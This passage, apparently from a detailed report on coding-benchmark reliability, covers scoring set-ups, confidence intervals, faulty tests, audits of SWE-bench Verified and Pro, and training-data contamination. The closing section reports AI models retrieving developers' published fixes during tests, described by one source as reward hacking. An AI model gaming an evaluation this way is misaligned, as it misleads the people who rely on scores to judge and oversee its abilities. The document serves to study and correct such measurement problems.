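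Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before and between its actions, also changes the score. More effort usually helps, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model scored best at medium effort on FrontierCode, which checks the quality of a patch as well as its behaviour. At higher settings it solved more tasks correctly but also made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file. Any change outside the task's scope counts as a failure on FrontierCode.

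Evaluators also limit how long a model may work. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task, on a machine with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Epoch AI instead limits tokens on Verified, allowing 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached from earlier steps. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI has seen this only in abnormal cases, such as a model stuck in a loop.

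Tighter limits can make a benchmark substantially understate a model's ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard time limits. Its score rose to 92.1% when Anthropic raised the limit to four hours, about four times the standard, and included the maintainers' fixes to some tasks. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes. Because both changes were made together, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the extra time.

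In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified all at once and retested the most important models. The same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI labelled the new set-up version 2.0.0, and its standard graph now shows only results from that version onwards. Mixing results from before and after the upgrade would have made progress between models look faster than it was.

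### How precise a score is

Even with a fixed set-up, a score is an estimate if the aim is to know how a model would do on other tasks of the same kind. For a resolve rate p on N tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is about ±3.5 points, and for 70% on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, about ±8.4 points. The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws from a large pool. But Brand and Denain note that nearly half of Verified's tasks come from Django, so results on them tend to rise and fall together. The uncertainty about how the model would do on other Python projects is therefore larger than 3.5 points.

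Two models can often be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest, provided that both attempt the same tasks. Imagine that model A resolves 400 of 500 tasks and model B resolves 380:

| | B resolves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A resolves | 370 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 90 |

If the models had attempted two separate sets of 500 tasks, the interval for A's 4-point lead would be ±5.1 points, which is too wide to rule out a tie. But here both models faced the same easy and hard tasks, and they had the same result on 460 of them. Only the 40 others can separate the models, and A won 30 of those. If b is the number that only A resolves and c the number that only B resolves, the standard error of the difference is

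√(((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²) / N).

This gives an interval of ±2.5 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance.

The advantage of using the same tasks depends on how much the models' successes overlap. If A had resolved 90 tasks that B didn't, and B had resolved 70 that A didn't, the lead would be the same but the interval would be ±4.9 points, hardly narrower than with separate tasks. Jimenez and colleagues found a small overlap in 2023, when they gave models the files that needed editing. Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, a model they had trained, resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama resolved. Readers need the results for each task to make this kind of comparison, and a published percentage doesn't include them.

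Running every task several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but it doesn't add tasks. If a task requires a function name that nobody could guess, five attempts will probably all fail, and the last four will add little information. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 67.4% over five runs of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Treating these as 565 independent results gives an interval of ±3.9 points, while counting only one result per task gives ±8.6. The correct interval is between the two, and is closer to ±8.6 the more consistently the model passes or fails each task.

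Published standard errors don't always make clear whether they treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. The system card for Fable 5.1 gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that Anthropic ran 10 or 15 times each. Treating all 990 of Fable 5.1's runs as independent gives 1.6 points, so the published range appears to rest on that assumption. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks with 10 to 12 runs each, the card gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Treating those runs as independent would give less than 2 points, so these figures seem to account for the repeated runs. A reader who compared the two sets of figures would wrongly conclude that the first benchmark is about twice as precise.

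### Scores since 2023

In the first published result, Claude 2 scored 1.96% with one response to each of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench. Most later scores come from models run with scaffolds and on the easier Verified set, so scores have risen because the test changed as well as because models improved. By June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 62.3% on Verified, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold. The table adds figures that Anthropic published in 2026 for its own models, with those for the newer models averaged over five runs.

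| Model | Published | Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | not reported | 81.2% |

The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is far larger than sampling error could explain on either benchmark. On Verified, the difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 amounts to eight tasks out of 500. Verified has little room left to separate the best models, especially since Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of its tasks are faulty.

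SWE-bench Pro followed the same course more quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Progress at the top then slowed. In September, Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by only two points, 81.2% to 79.2%, and the sampling error for a score at that level on 731 tasks is about ±2.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind at 64.6%, but that figure comes from OpenAI or a public leaderboard, and the CAIS results show how much a difference in set-up can affect scores.

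Developers have begun to report other benchmarks instead of SWE-bench. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives no score for any version of SWE-bench. The two coding benchmarks it lists are FrontierCode 2.0, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the second version of FrontierSWE, on which they scored 69.9% and 65.5%.

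## When the tests misjudge a patch

A benchmark's tests can reject a correct patch or accept an incorrect one. Wrong rejections lower a model's score and wrong acceptances raise it, so the total can look plausible even when the tests misjudge many patches. The estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken includes both kinds of error.

### Four kinds of fault

Overly strict tests require a detail that the issue leaves open. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of pylint-4551, a task about a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The tool ignored type hints, the notes in a program that state what kind of value a variable holds, and a user wanted the diagrams to show them. The developer's fix added a new function, which the test file imports by name:

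```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention the name `get_annotation`. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an error at this line and runs none of the tests in the file. OpenAI's reviewers tried to screen out tasks like this when they selected SWE-bench Verified, but this one remained.

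A strict test can also accept only one value where several would be reasonable. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) describe a Django task in which a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the user's input, as the field already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

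Other tests check behaviour that nobody asked the model to change. The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, an algebra library function that finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function leaves out the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing answer correctly but failed the tests for the two issues they had not been given.

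A misleading issue description can lead a model to write a patch that fails the tests. In pylint-4661, a user asks pylint to stop saving its data in its own folder and to follow a common standard. According to the issue, that standard puts such data under `~/.local/share/`, but the test requires the system's cache folder. None of the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed, although many patches used the location given in the issue.

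These three faults lower scores, but low-coverage tests raise them because they check too little of what the issue asks for. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django's administration pages, where a "Save as new" button copies a record. Django showed the button to users who had permission to change records, but making a copy should require permission to add them. One model's patch required both permissions, so a user who could add records but not change them still didn't see the button. The patch passed because the original tests didn't include such a user.

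The boundaries between these categories depend partly on whether an auditor would change the tests or the task description. OpenAI first called tests for unrequested behaviour "wide tests" and later renamed the category "underspecified prompts". Deleting the extra tests would fix the mismatch in sympy-18199, but so would adding the other two issues to the description.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

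OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and audited it again in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

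| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests for unrequested behaviour | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate cannot be extended to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose to review tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of how researchers decide whether patches are correct. But if the engineers' judgments were right, at least 16.4% of the tasks are faulty, since OpenAI did not review the other 362.

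The selection also left out most tasks with low-coverage tests. If a task's tests accept almost any attempt, o3 would probably have passed them in every run, and the task would not have been among the 138.

In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) to be faulty. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be faulty, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved.

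Part of the gap between 6% and 16.4% arises because OpenAI looked at 138 difficult tasks instead of 85. A 35% fault rate among those 138 would give 48 faulty tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark. The rest of the gap comes from the higher fault rate that OpenAI found. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that higher rate, because the 95% confidence interval for 14 faults in 40 tasks is only about 22% to 50%.

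Different definitions may explain some of the remaining gap. OpenAI's rate for overly strict tests alone, 35.5%, is almost the same as Brand and Denain's total, so Brand and Denain may have counted fewer of the tests for unrequested behaviour. They did count some, however, and set out to judge harshly. They classed one task as faulty because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes. The number of reviewers probably mattered too. OpenAI had at least six people look at each task, and the checks on Longtail-SWE showed that a single reviewer can easily miss a fault.

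Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its website, though the same page still cites the 5% to 10% estimate. OpenAI's count is better supported because its reviewers examined every task in the sample and a second team checked their findings.

### Scores above 83.6%

If the 82 faulty tasks could not be passed, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6%, or 418 of 500 tasks. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, or about 477 tasks per run. Even if it solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed about 59 of the faulty ones.

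Some of those tasks may be more solvable than the reviewers thought. A model might call its new function `get_annotation` because the same file already has one called `get_visibility`. While repairing `nthroot_mod`, it might notice the function's other defects and fix those too. The model may also have seen the developer's fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which was one of the first signs that led the company to look for memorised solutions.

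A score above 83.6% therefore depends partly on matching choices that the issue doesn't state, by guessing, following the project's habits or remembering them. This makes small differences between top scores hard to interpret. For example, the eight tasks that separate Claude Mythos 5 from Claude Mythos Preview could all be among the 82.

### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead of Verified. It then audited Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation in July.

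An automated filter first examined all 731 public tasks, using the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected each repository, ran its tests and studied why attempts had failed. After several passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second review, five experienced engineers assessed each task, judging it from the description, tests and reference patch before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

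The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the 30% estimate is accurate only if the filter missed few faults.

As on Verified, the best scores are higher than the share of sound tasks. When OpenAI published the audit, the top score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests make a task easier, so they could explain up to 69 of these passes. The model must also have passed at least 36 tasks with some other main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description.

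Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, had published a different kind of audit in May, which counted wrong verdicts on individual patches. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Compared with this judge, the tests had a wrong-rejection rate of 24% and a wrong-acceptance rate of 8.5%.

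Accounts differ on what these percentages measure, but both are almost certainly shares of all trials. VentureBeat writes that the tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time, which suggests a share of the correct patches. But the same article reports that 32% of all verdicts were wrong. If 24% were a share of the correct patches and 8.5% a share of the incorrect ones, the overall error rate would lie between those two numbers. Instead, it is close to their sum, 32.5%. Noqta, a website that also covered the audit, puts the number of trials on SWE-bench Pro at 789, which means about 189 wrong rejections and 67 wrong acceptances.

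This changes how bad the tests look. Suppose that half of the trials passed the tests (an invented figure). The full breakdown, as percentages of all trials, would be:

| | Judge finds the patch correct | Judge finds the patch incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 41.5% | 8.5% | 50% |
| Tests fail | 24% | 26% | 50% |
| Total | 65.5% | 34.5% | 100% |

In this example the tests reject 24 of every 65.5 correct patches, or 37%, and accept 8.5 of every 34.5 incorrect ones, or 25%. Someone who misreads the published figures would think both error rates are much lower.

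The audit also has weaknesses. Its judge was a language model, which could also be wrong, and its trials came from only 30 tasks. One overly strict test can reject almost every correct patch for a task, and each task accounts for about 26 trials, so seven or eight bad tasks could produce all 189 wrong rejections. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result, because DeepSWE competes with SWE-bench Pro. In the same audit, DeepSWE's tests had only 1.1% wrong rejections and 0.3% wrong acceptances. Datacurve has published the DeepSWE tasks and the records of its runs, so others can check its work. OpenAI used human reviewers and found that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, which makes a high error rate on that benchmark more believable.

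### Adding stronger tests

One way to repair low-coverage tests is to write more of them. Yu and colleagues automated this with a system called SWE-ABS, which uses GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for each task in Verified:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and its tests, and writes additional tests. It then rewrites any that seem to depend on incidental details of the reference patch.
2. A program finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
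3. GPT-5 makes mutants, altered versions of the reference patch that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests.
4. Three separate model judgments decide, by majority, whether each mutant really behaves differently from the reference patch.
5. GPT-5 writes new tests to catch the faulty mutants, and loosens any tests that reject mutants with the same behaviour as the reference patch.

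The mutants matter because a test can run a line without checking its result. The tests from the first step alone caught at least one wrongly accepted patch in 190 tasks. Covering the missed lines raised this only to 198, while adding the tests based on mutants raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

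Stronger tests can also wrongly reject more patches. In pytest-7205, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The developer's fix displayed the data safely and happened to shorten the output to 42 characters. One of the new tests made that length the maximum, although the issue didn't ask for any limit. A patch that used the display function's normal limit of 240 characters would have fixed the crash but failed that test.

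Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to the reference patch in this way, despite two steps in the automated process meant to prevent this. They revised or removed those tests before producing their main results. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests rejected 1,683 patches. The other 501 rejections, almost a quarter of the total, depend on the manual corrections being right.

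Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks that had received problematic new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. That second share is unknown. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but they were sorting the patches by type of error, not independently checking whether each rejection was justified.

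Some rejections are open to dispute. In django-10973, the developer changed how Django passes a database password to another program, and the reference patch converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues added a test with a numeric password, and 25 patches that skipped the conversion failed it. A numeric password would cause an error in those patches, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't include numeric passwords, so another auditor might call the new test too strict.

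Such questions are often hard to settle. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier audit, PatchDiff, used generated tests to compare 877 patches that had passed with the reference patches, and found differences in behaviour in 260. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

The PatchDiff researchers also ran all of each project's available tests, not just the files that the standard grader runs, and 68 of the 877 accepted patches (7.8%) failed. These wrong acceptances are harder to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, so the result doesn't depend on a model's idea of what the software should do.

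A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, each of which at least one submission had passed. The stronger tests rejected previously accepted patches for 97 of these tasks and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. They describe manually checking for overly strict new tests only on Verified, so the figure for Pro may include more rejections of correct patches.

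### Loosening strict tests

Aggarwal and Hu worked on the opposite problem, overly strict tests, in November 2026. These are harder to detect automatically than weak tests, because an incorrect patch that passes proves a test is weak, but a patch that fails may just be wrong.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each task, but not the repository or the reference patch. Each model had to imagine competent developers who had read the description but not seen the tests. If some reasonable and correct fix by such a developer would fail the tests, the model was to score the task 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. They flagged a task only if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

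They checked this method on 206 tasks for which there was already strong evidence. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviews had found overly strict, and 4% of a set of tasks that reviewers had approved and nearly all leading submissions had solved. These were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

Across the full benchmarks, the method flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks, or 23%, and 258 of Pro's 731, or 35%. The 30 best submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Difficulty explains only part of this gap, because even among tasks that reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

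To find out whether the tests were rejecting correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests. They told it to remove a requirement only if the description left that point open, and allowed it to decline if it judged the tests fair. The loosened tests had to fail on the original code, pass with the reference patch and still accept patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then regraded 2,186 patches from 108 of the flagged tasks, all of which had failed only the fail-to-pass tests.

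With the loosened tests, 61% of these patches passed. Loosening any test is likely to let more patches through, including incorrect ones, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure as a comparison on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. In one version, Claude had to loosen a requirement even though its instructions said that the tests were fine. In another, it could decline, and it did not see the earlier judgments.

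| Tasks | Instructions for loosening the tests | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Shown the judges' findings, may decline | 93 | 61% of 2,186 |
| 108 flagged | Not shown the findings, may decline | 82 | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 unflagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 | 29% of 417 |
| 79 unflagged | Not shown any findings, may decline | 0 | 0% of 417 |

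The forced comparison is the most informative. The difference between 61% and 29% has a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 50 points, so the flagged tests seem to be unusually strict. But most of the passes in the forced condition came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu examined some of those patches and found that in four of the five tasks, loosening the test had let through incorrect patches, which missed a case that the removed requirement had rightly covered.

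The 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5, which left the tests of every unflagged task unchanged, was also one of the two judges, so its decisions partly repeated its earlier scores, as Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge. They also left out the 87 tasks whose tests only one judge had scored as too strict, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

Some of the loosened tests are too loose. In pylint-4661, the new test accepts the folder that the issue asks for, and all 30 patches that had failed now pass. But it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, a temporary location that the issue does not support. The checks on the loosened tests can't detect this, because they confirm only that the original code still fails and that patches that used to pass still pass.

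If every newly accepted patch counted as a success, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits because some of the patches may be wrong. The procedure is cheap compared with a review by engineers. All the model calls in the study, including those for the comparisons, cost $138.

### The same patches under different tests

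Stronger tests can only lower the score of a fixed set of patches, and looser tests can only raise it. Neither change by itself shows that the new score is more accurate. Several submissions appear in both studies, and their results show how much scores depend on the tests. The last column subtracts the tasks lost in the first study and adds those gained in the second.

| Submission to Verified | Original tests | Stronger tests | Loosened tests | Both changes |
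|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% | 71.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 81.8% | 71.2% |

The combined figures are rough because nobody has run the stronger tests on the patches that pass only the loosened tests. They suggest that the errors partly cancel out in the total but affect the ranking. TRAE's seven-point lead over OpenHands under the original tests disappears after both changes.

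Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be easy to add for Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu's flags identify 383 tasks with no agreed sign of overly strict tests.

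But removing the flagged tasks would also make the benchmark easier. The method flagged only 13% of the tasks that should take a developer less than 15 minutes, but 58% of those that should take more than an hour. Only 19 of the 45 longest tasks would remain. The best submissions already solve 88% of the unflagged tasks on average, so the remaining tasks would be less useful for separating strong models.

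## When the solution is already known or can be found

Most repair benchmarks reuse bugs that developers have already fixed in public. A model can therefore pass on a bug it couldn't have repaired by itself, either because the fix was in its training data (contamination) or because it finds the published fix while working on the task (solution lookup). Contamination is harder to deal with because an evaluator cannot remove what a trained model has already learned. An evaluator can try to block lookup by restricting what the model can access during the test, and can check the record of the model's commands for signs of it.

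### Questioning models about the tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether models had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, adapting its approach to their answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the answer revealed, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the solutions, another judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI then reviewed the strong examples by hand and published one for each model.

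Gemini 3 Flash had the least help, receiving only the task identifier, django-11099. It described the issue, a bug that let usernames end in a newline, and reproduced the reference patch, including the line numbers. The regular expression in its patch began with `^`, as in the developer's fix, although the issue had proposed `\A`. The model therefore probably knew the fix itself or a later version of Django, not just the issue.

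GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of an issue about Django's login code. Django was querying its database even when nobody had supplied a username. The developer added two lines:

```diff
     if username is None:
         username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
+    if username is None or password is None:
+        return
```

GPT-5.2 recalled both new lines, and OpenAI describes its answer as the exact reference patch. But the model put the lines at the start of the function, before Django checks whether the username was passed under another label, such as `email`. There, they would reject valid logins from any program that uses such a label.

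Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function to change in a task from astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix had removed. The quotation doesn't prove that the model had seen the fix. The fix only deleted code, so the quoted lines were already in astropy's source, and the model could have learned them from an ordinary copy of the library. It would also see them in the repository during a real test.

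The clearest example of memory helping a model is GPT-5.2's attempt at django-14725. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI attributes this information to Django's release notes. Without it, a model would have had to guess the name, as with other overly strict tests. Removing reference patches from training data would not have eliminated this advantage, because release notes, documentation and later versions of the code contain the same details.

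### How many points does memory add?

A model that recalls material from a benchmark must have seen it before, but its score may not depend on that. The model may remember the solution to a task that it could have solved anyway. The issue for django-11099, for instance, contains a working regular expression. OpenAI's published findings don't include the share of tasks each model remembered or an estimate of the effect on scores.

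Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimate how common recall is. They showed models each Verified issue piece by piece, and human experts judged whether the answers contained details not yet revealed. Each model showed clear signs of prior exposure on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

Such recall doesn't always lead to a pass. *SaltBench* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 failed two of 15 Verified tasks. On both, it wrote lines from the published fix before reading anything that could have shown them, but it ran out of its 40 permitted tool calls before finishing.

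To measure the effect on scores, researchers need to know how the model would have done without the memory. In an early attempt in 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on tasks from before and after the start of that year. With the relevant files supplied, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Two of the other four models did slightly better on the newer tasks. GPT-4's score fell from 1.96% to zero, but they had tested it on only a quarter of the benchmark. They found the result largely promising. But with every score below 5%, the comparison could easily have missed a small advantage, and it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

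Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues and renamed the projects' own files, functions and classes, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten versions still had the bug and otherwise worked as before. A program restored the original names in each finished patch before grading.

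| Model | Tasks | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Verified, all 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Verified, all 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Verified, all 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Verified, 300 with the strongest signs of exposure | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-rebench, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% |

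New names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail used more than 80% of their extra steps to explore the repository. On one disguised Django task, the model took 217 steps instead of 37, though it eventually submitted the same patch.

The last row of the table is a control for the possibility that unfamiliar names make any repository harder to work with. GPT-5.4 mini did equally well with and without the disguise on tasks created after its release, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model that solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. On Verified, that model solved about 24% fewer tasks with the disguise. The same percentage drop from 19 would be four or five tasks, which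 random variation between runs could hide.

Remembered fixes also don't account for all of the drop. A developer who knows Django well would work more slowly too if somebody renamed everything in it, and that knowledge is useful for real work on Django. The losses of 6.0 to 14.4 points therefore reflect familiarity with the projects as a whole. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with the same ambiguity, in which models could name the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time on Verified, compared with at most 53% for files from outside the benchmark.

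Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, instead looked for tasks whose fixes a model probably hadn't seen. They assumed that training data contains recent copies of popular projects. They counted a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff and the model could complete rare snippets from that repository. For the Claude 4 models, only 174 of Verified's 500 tasks counted as clean.

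The ten best submissions scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark. The best of them, TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, which lost the most, fell from 70.4% to 62.1%. But the clean set contains a larger share of difficult tasks. Fixes that should take one to four hours make up 14% of it, compared with 8% of Verified. Reweighting the clean results to match Verified's mix of difficulty reduces TRAE's loss from 4.1 points to 1.2 and OpenHands's from 8.3 to 5.3.

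Wu and colleagues also report relative losses of at least 20% on the one-to-four-hour tasks alone. Each submission had only 21 to 25 clean tasks of that length, so a single task changes the score by four points or more. Most clean tasks count as clean because developers later removed or rewrote the fix, so they may differ from the other tasks in other ways too.

Among the best submissions for each model, the relative loss shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models depend less on memory. But newer models can still remember a great deal. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, measured how much of their code matched the original project in runs of 12 tokens. The overlap exceeded 50% on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and on none for eight other models.

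Anthropic checked its own models for copying on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and found signs of it in all three. A Claude-based auditor compared each model's patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the reference. It looked for signs such as identical comments and discounted similarities that any good solution would have. Removing every task flagged for any model shrank each benchmark by 8% to 15%. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, originally between 9.5 and 24.4 points, then narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

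This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the difference between those two models. But the auditor checks for copied text, so it could easily miss a case like `edit_only`, where a model remembers one crucial name and writes the rest itself. *SWE Atlas* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It found little overlap between passing answers and reference patches in its test-writing and refactoring tasks, but didn't treat this as proof that there was no contamination.

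The estimates for Verified range from about one point to more than ten, depending on the model and on whether general familiarity with a project counts as contamination. Memory is unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores since 2023, but it could explain a lead of two or three points.

### Finding the fix during the test

In some test environments, models could access the developers' fixes. CAIS found runs on SWE-bench Pro in which models used this access. It closed the gaps it knew about that allowed this, but warned that more capable models might find others and that other copies of the benchmark might still have the original gaps. Two published scores on the same 731 tasks may therefore come from tests that gave models different access to the fixes.

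Auditors have reported very different rates of lookup. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found it in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while most other models did not look up solutions. A talk on the findings, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), gave rates of 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The talk's figures count both successful and failed attempts, which may be why they are higher. The talk did not give exact denominators.

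Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a coding-tool company. An auditing agent judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. The model's score fell by 14 points when Cursor closed off access to the fixes, according to *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a blog post by the company Hyrax.

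As with contamination, the share of tasks affected is much larger than the number of points gained. If the model started at 69.2%, the score that Anthropic reports for it, retrieved fixes would account for about 44 points, yet the score fell by only 14. The model could apparently solve about two-thirds of the tasks with retrieved fixes without looking anything up.

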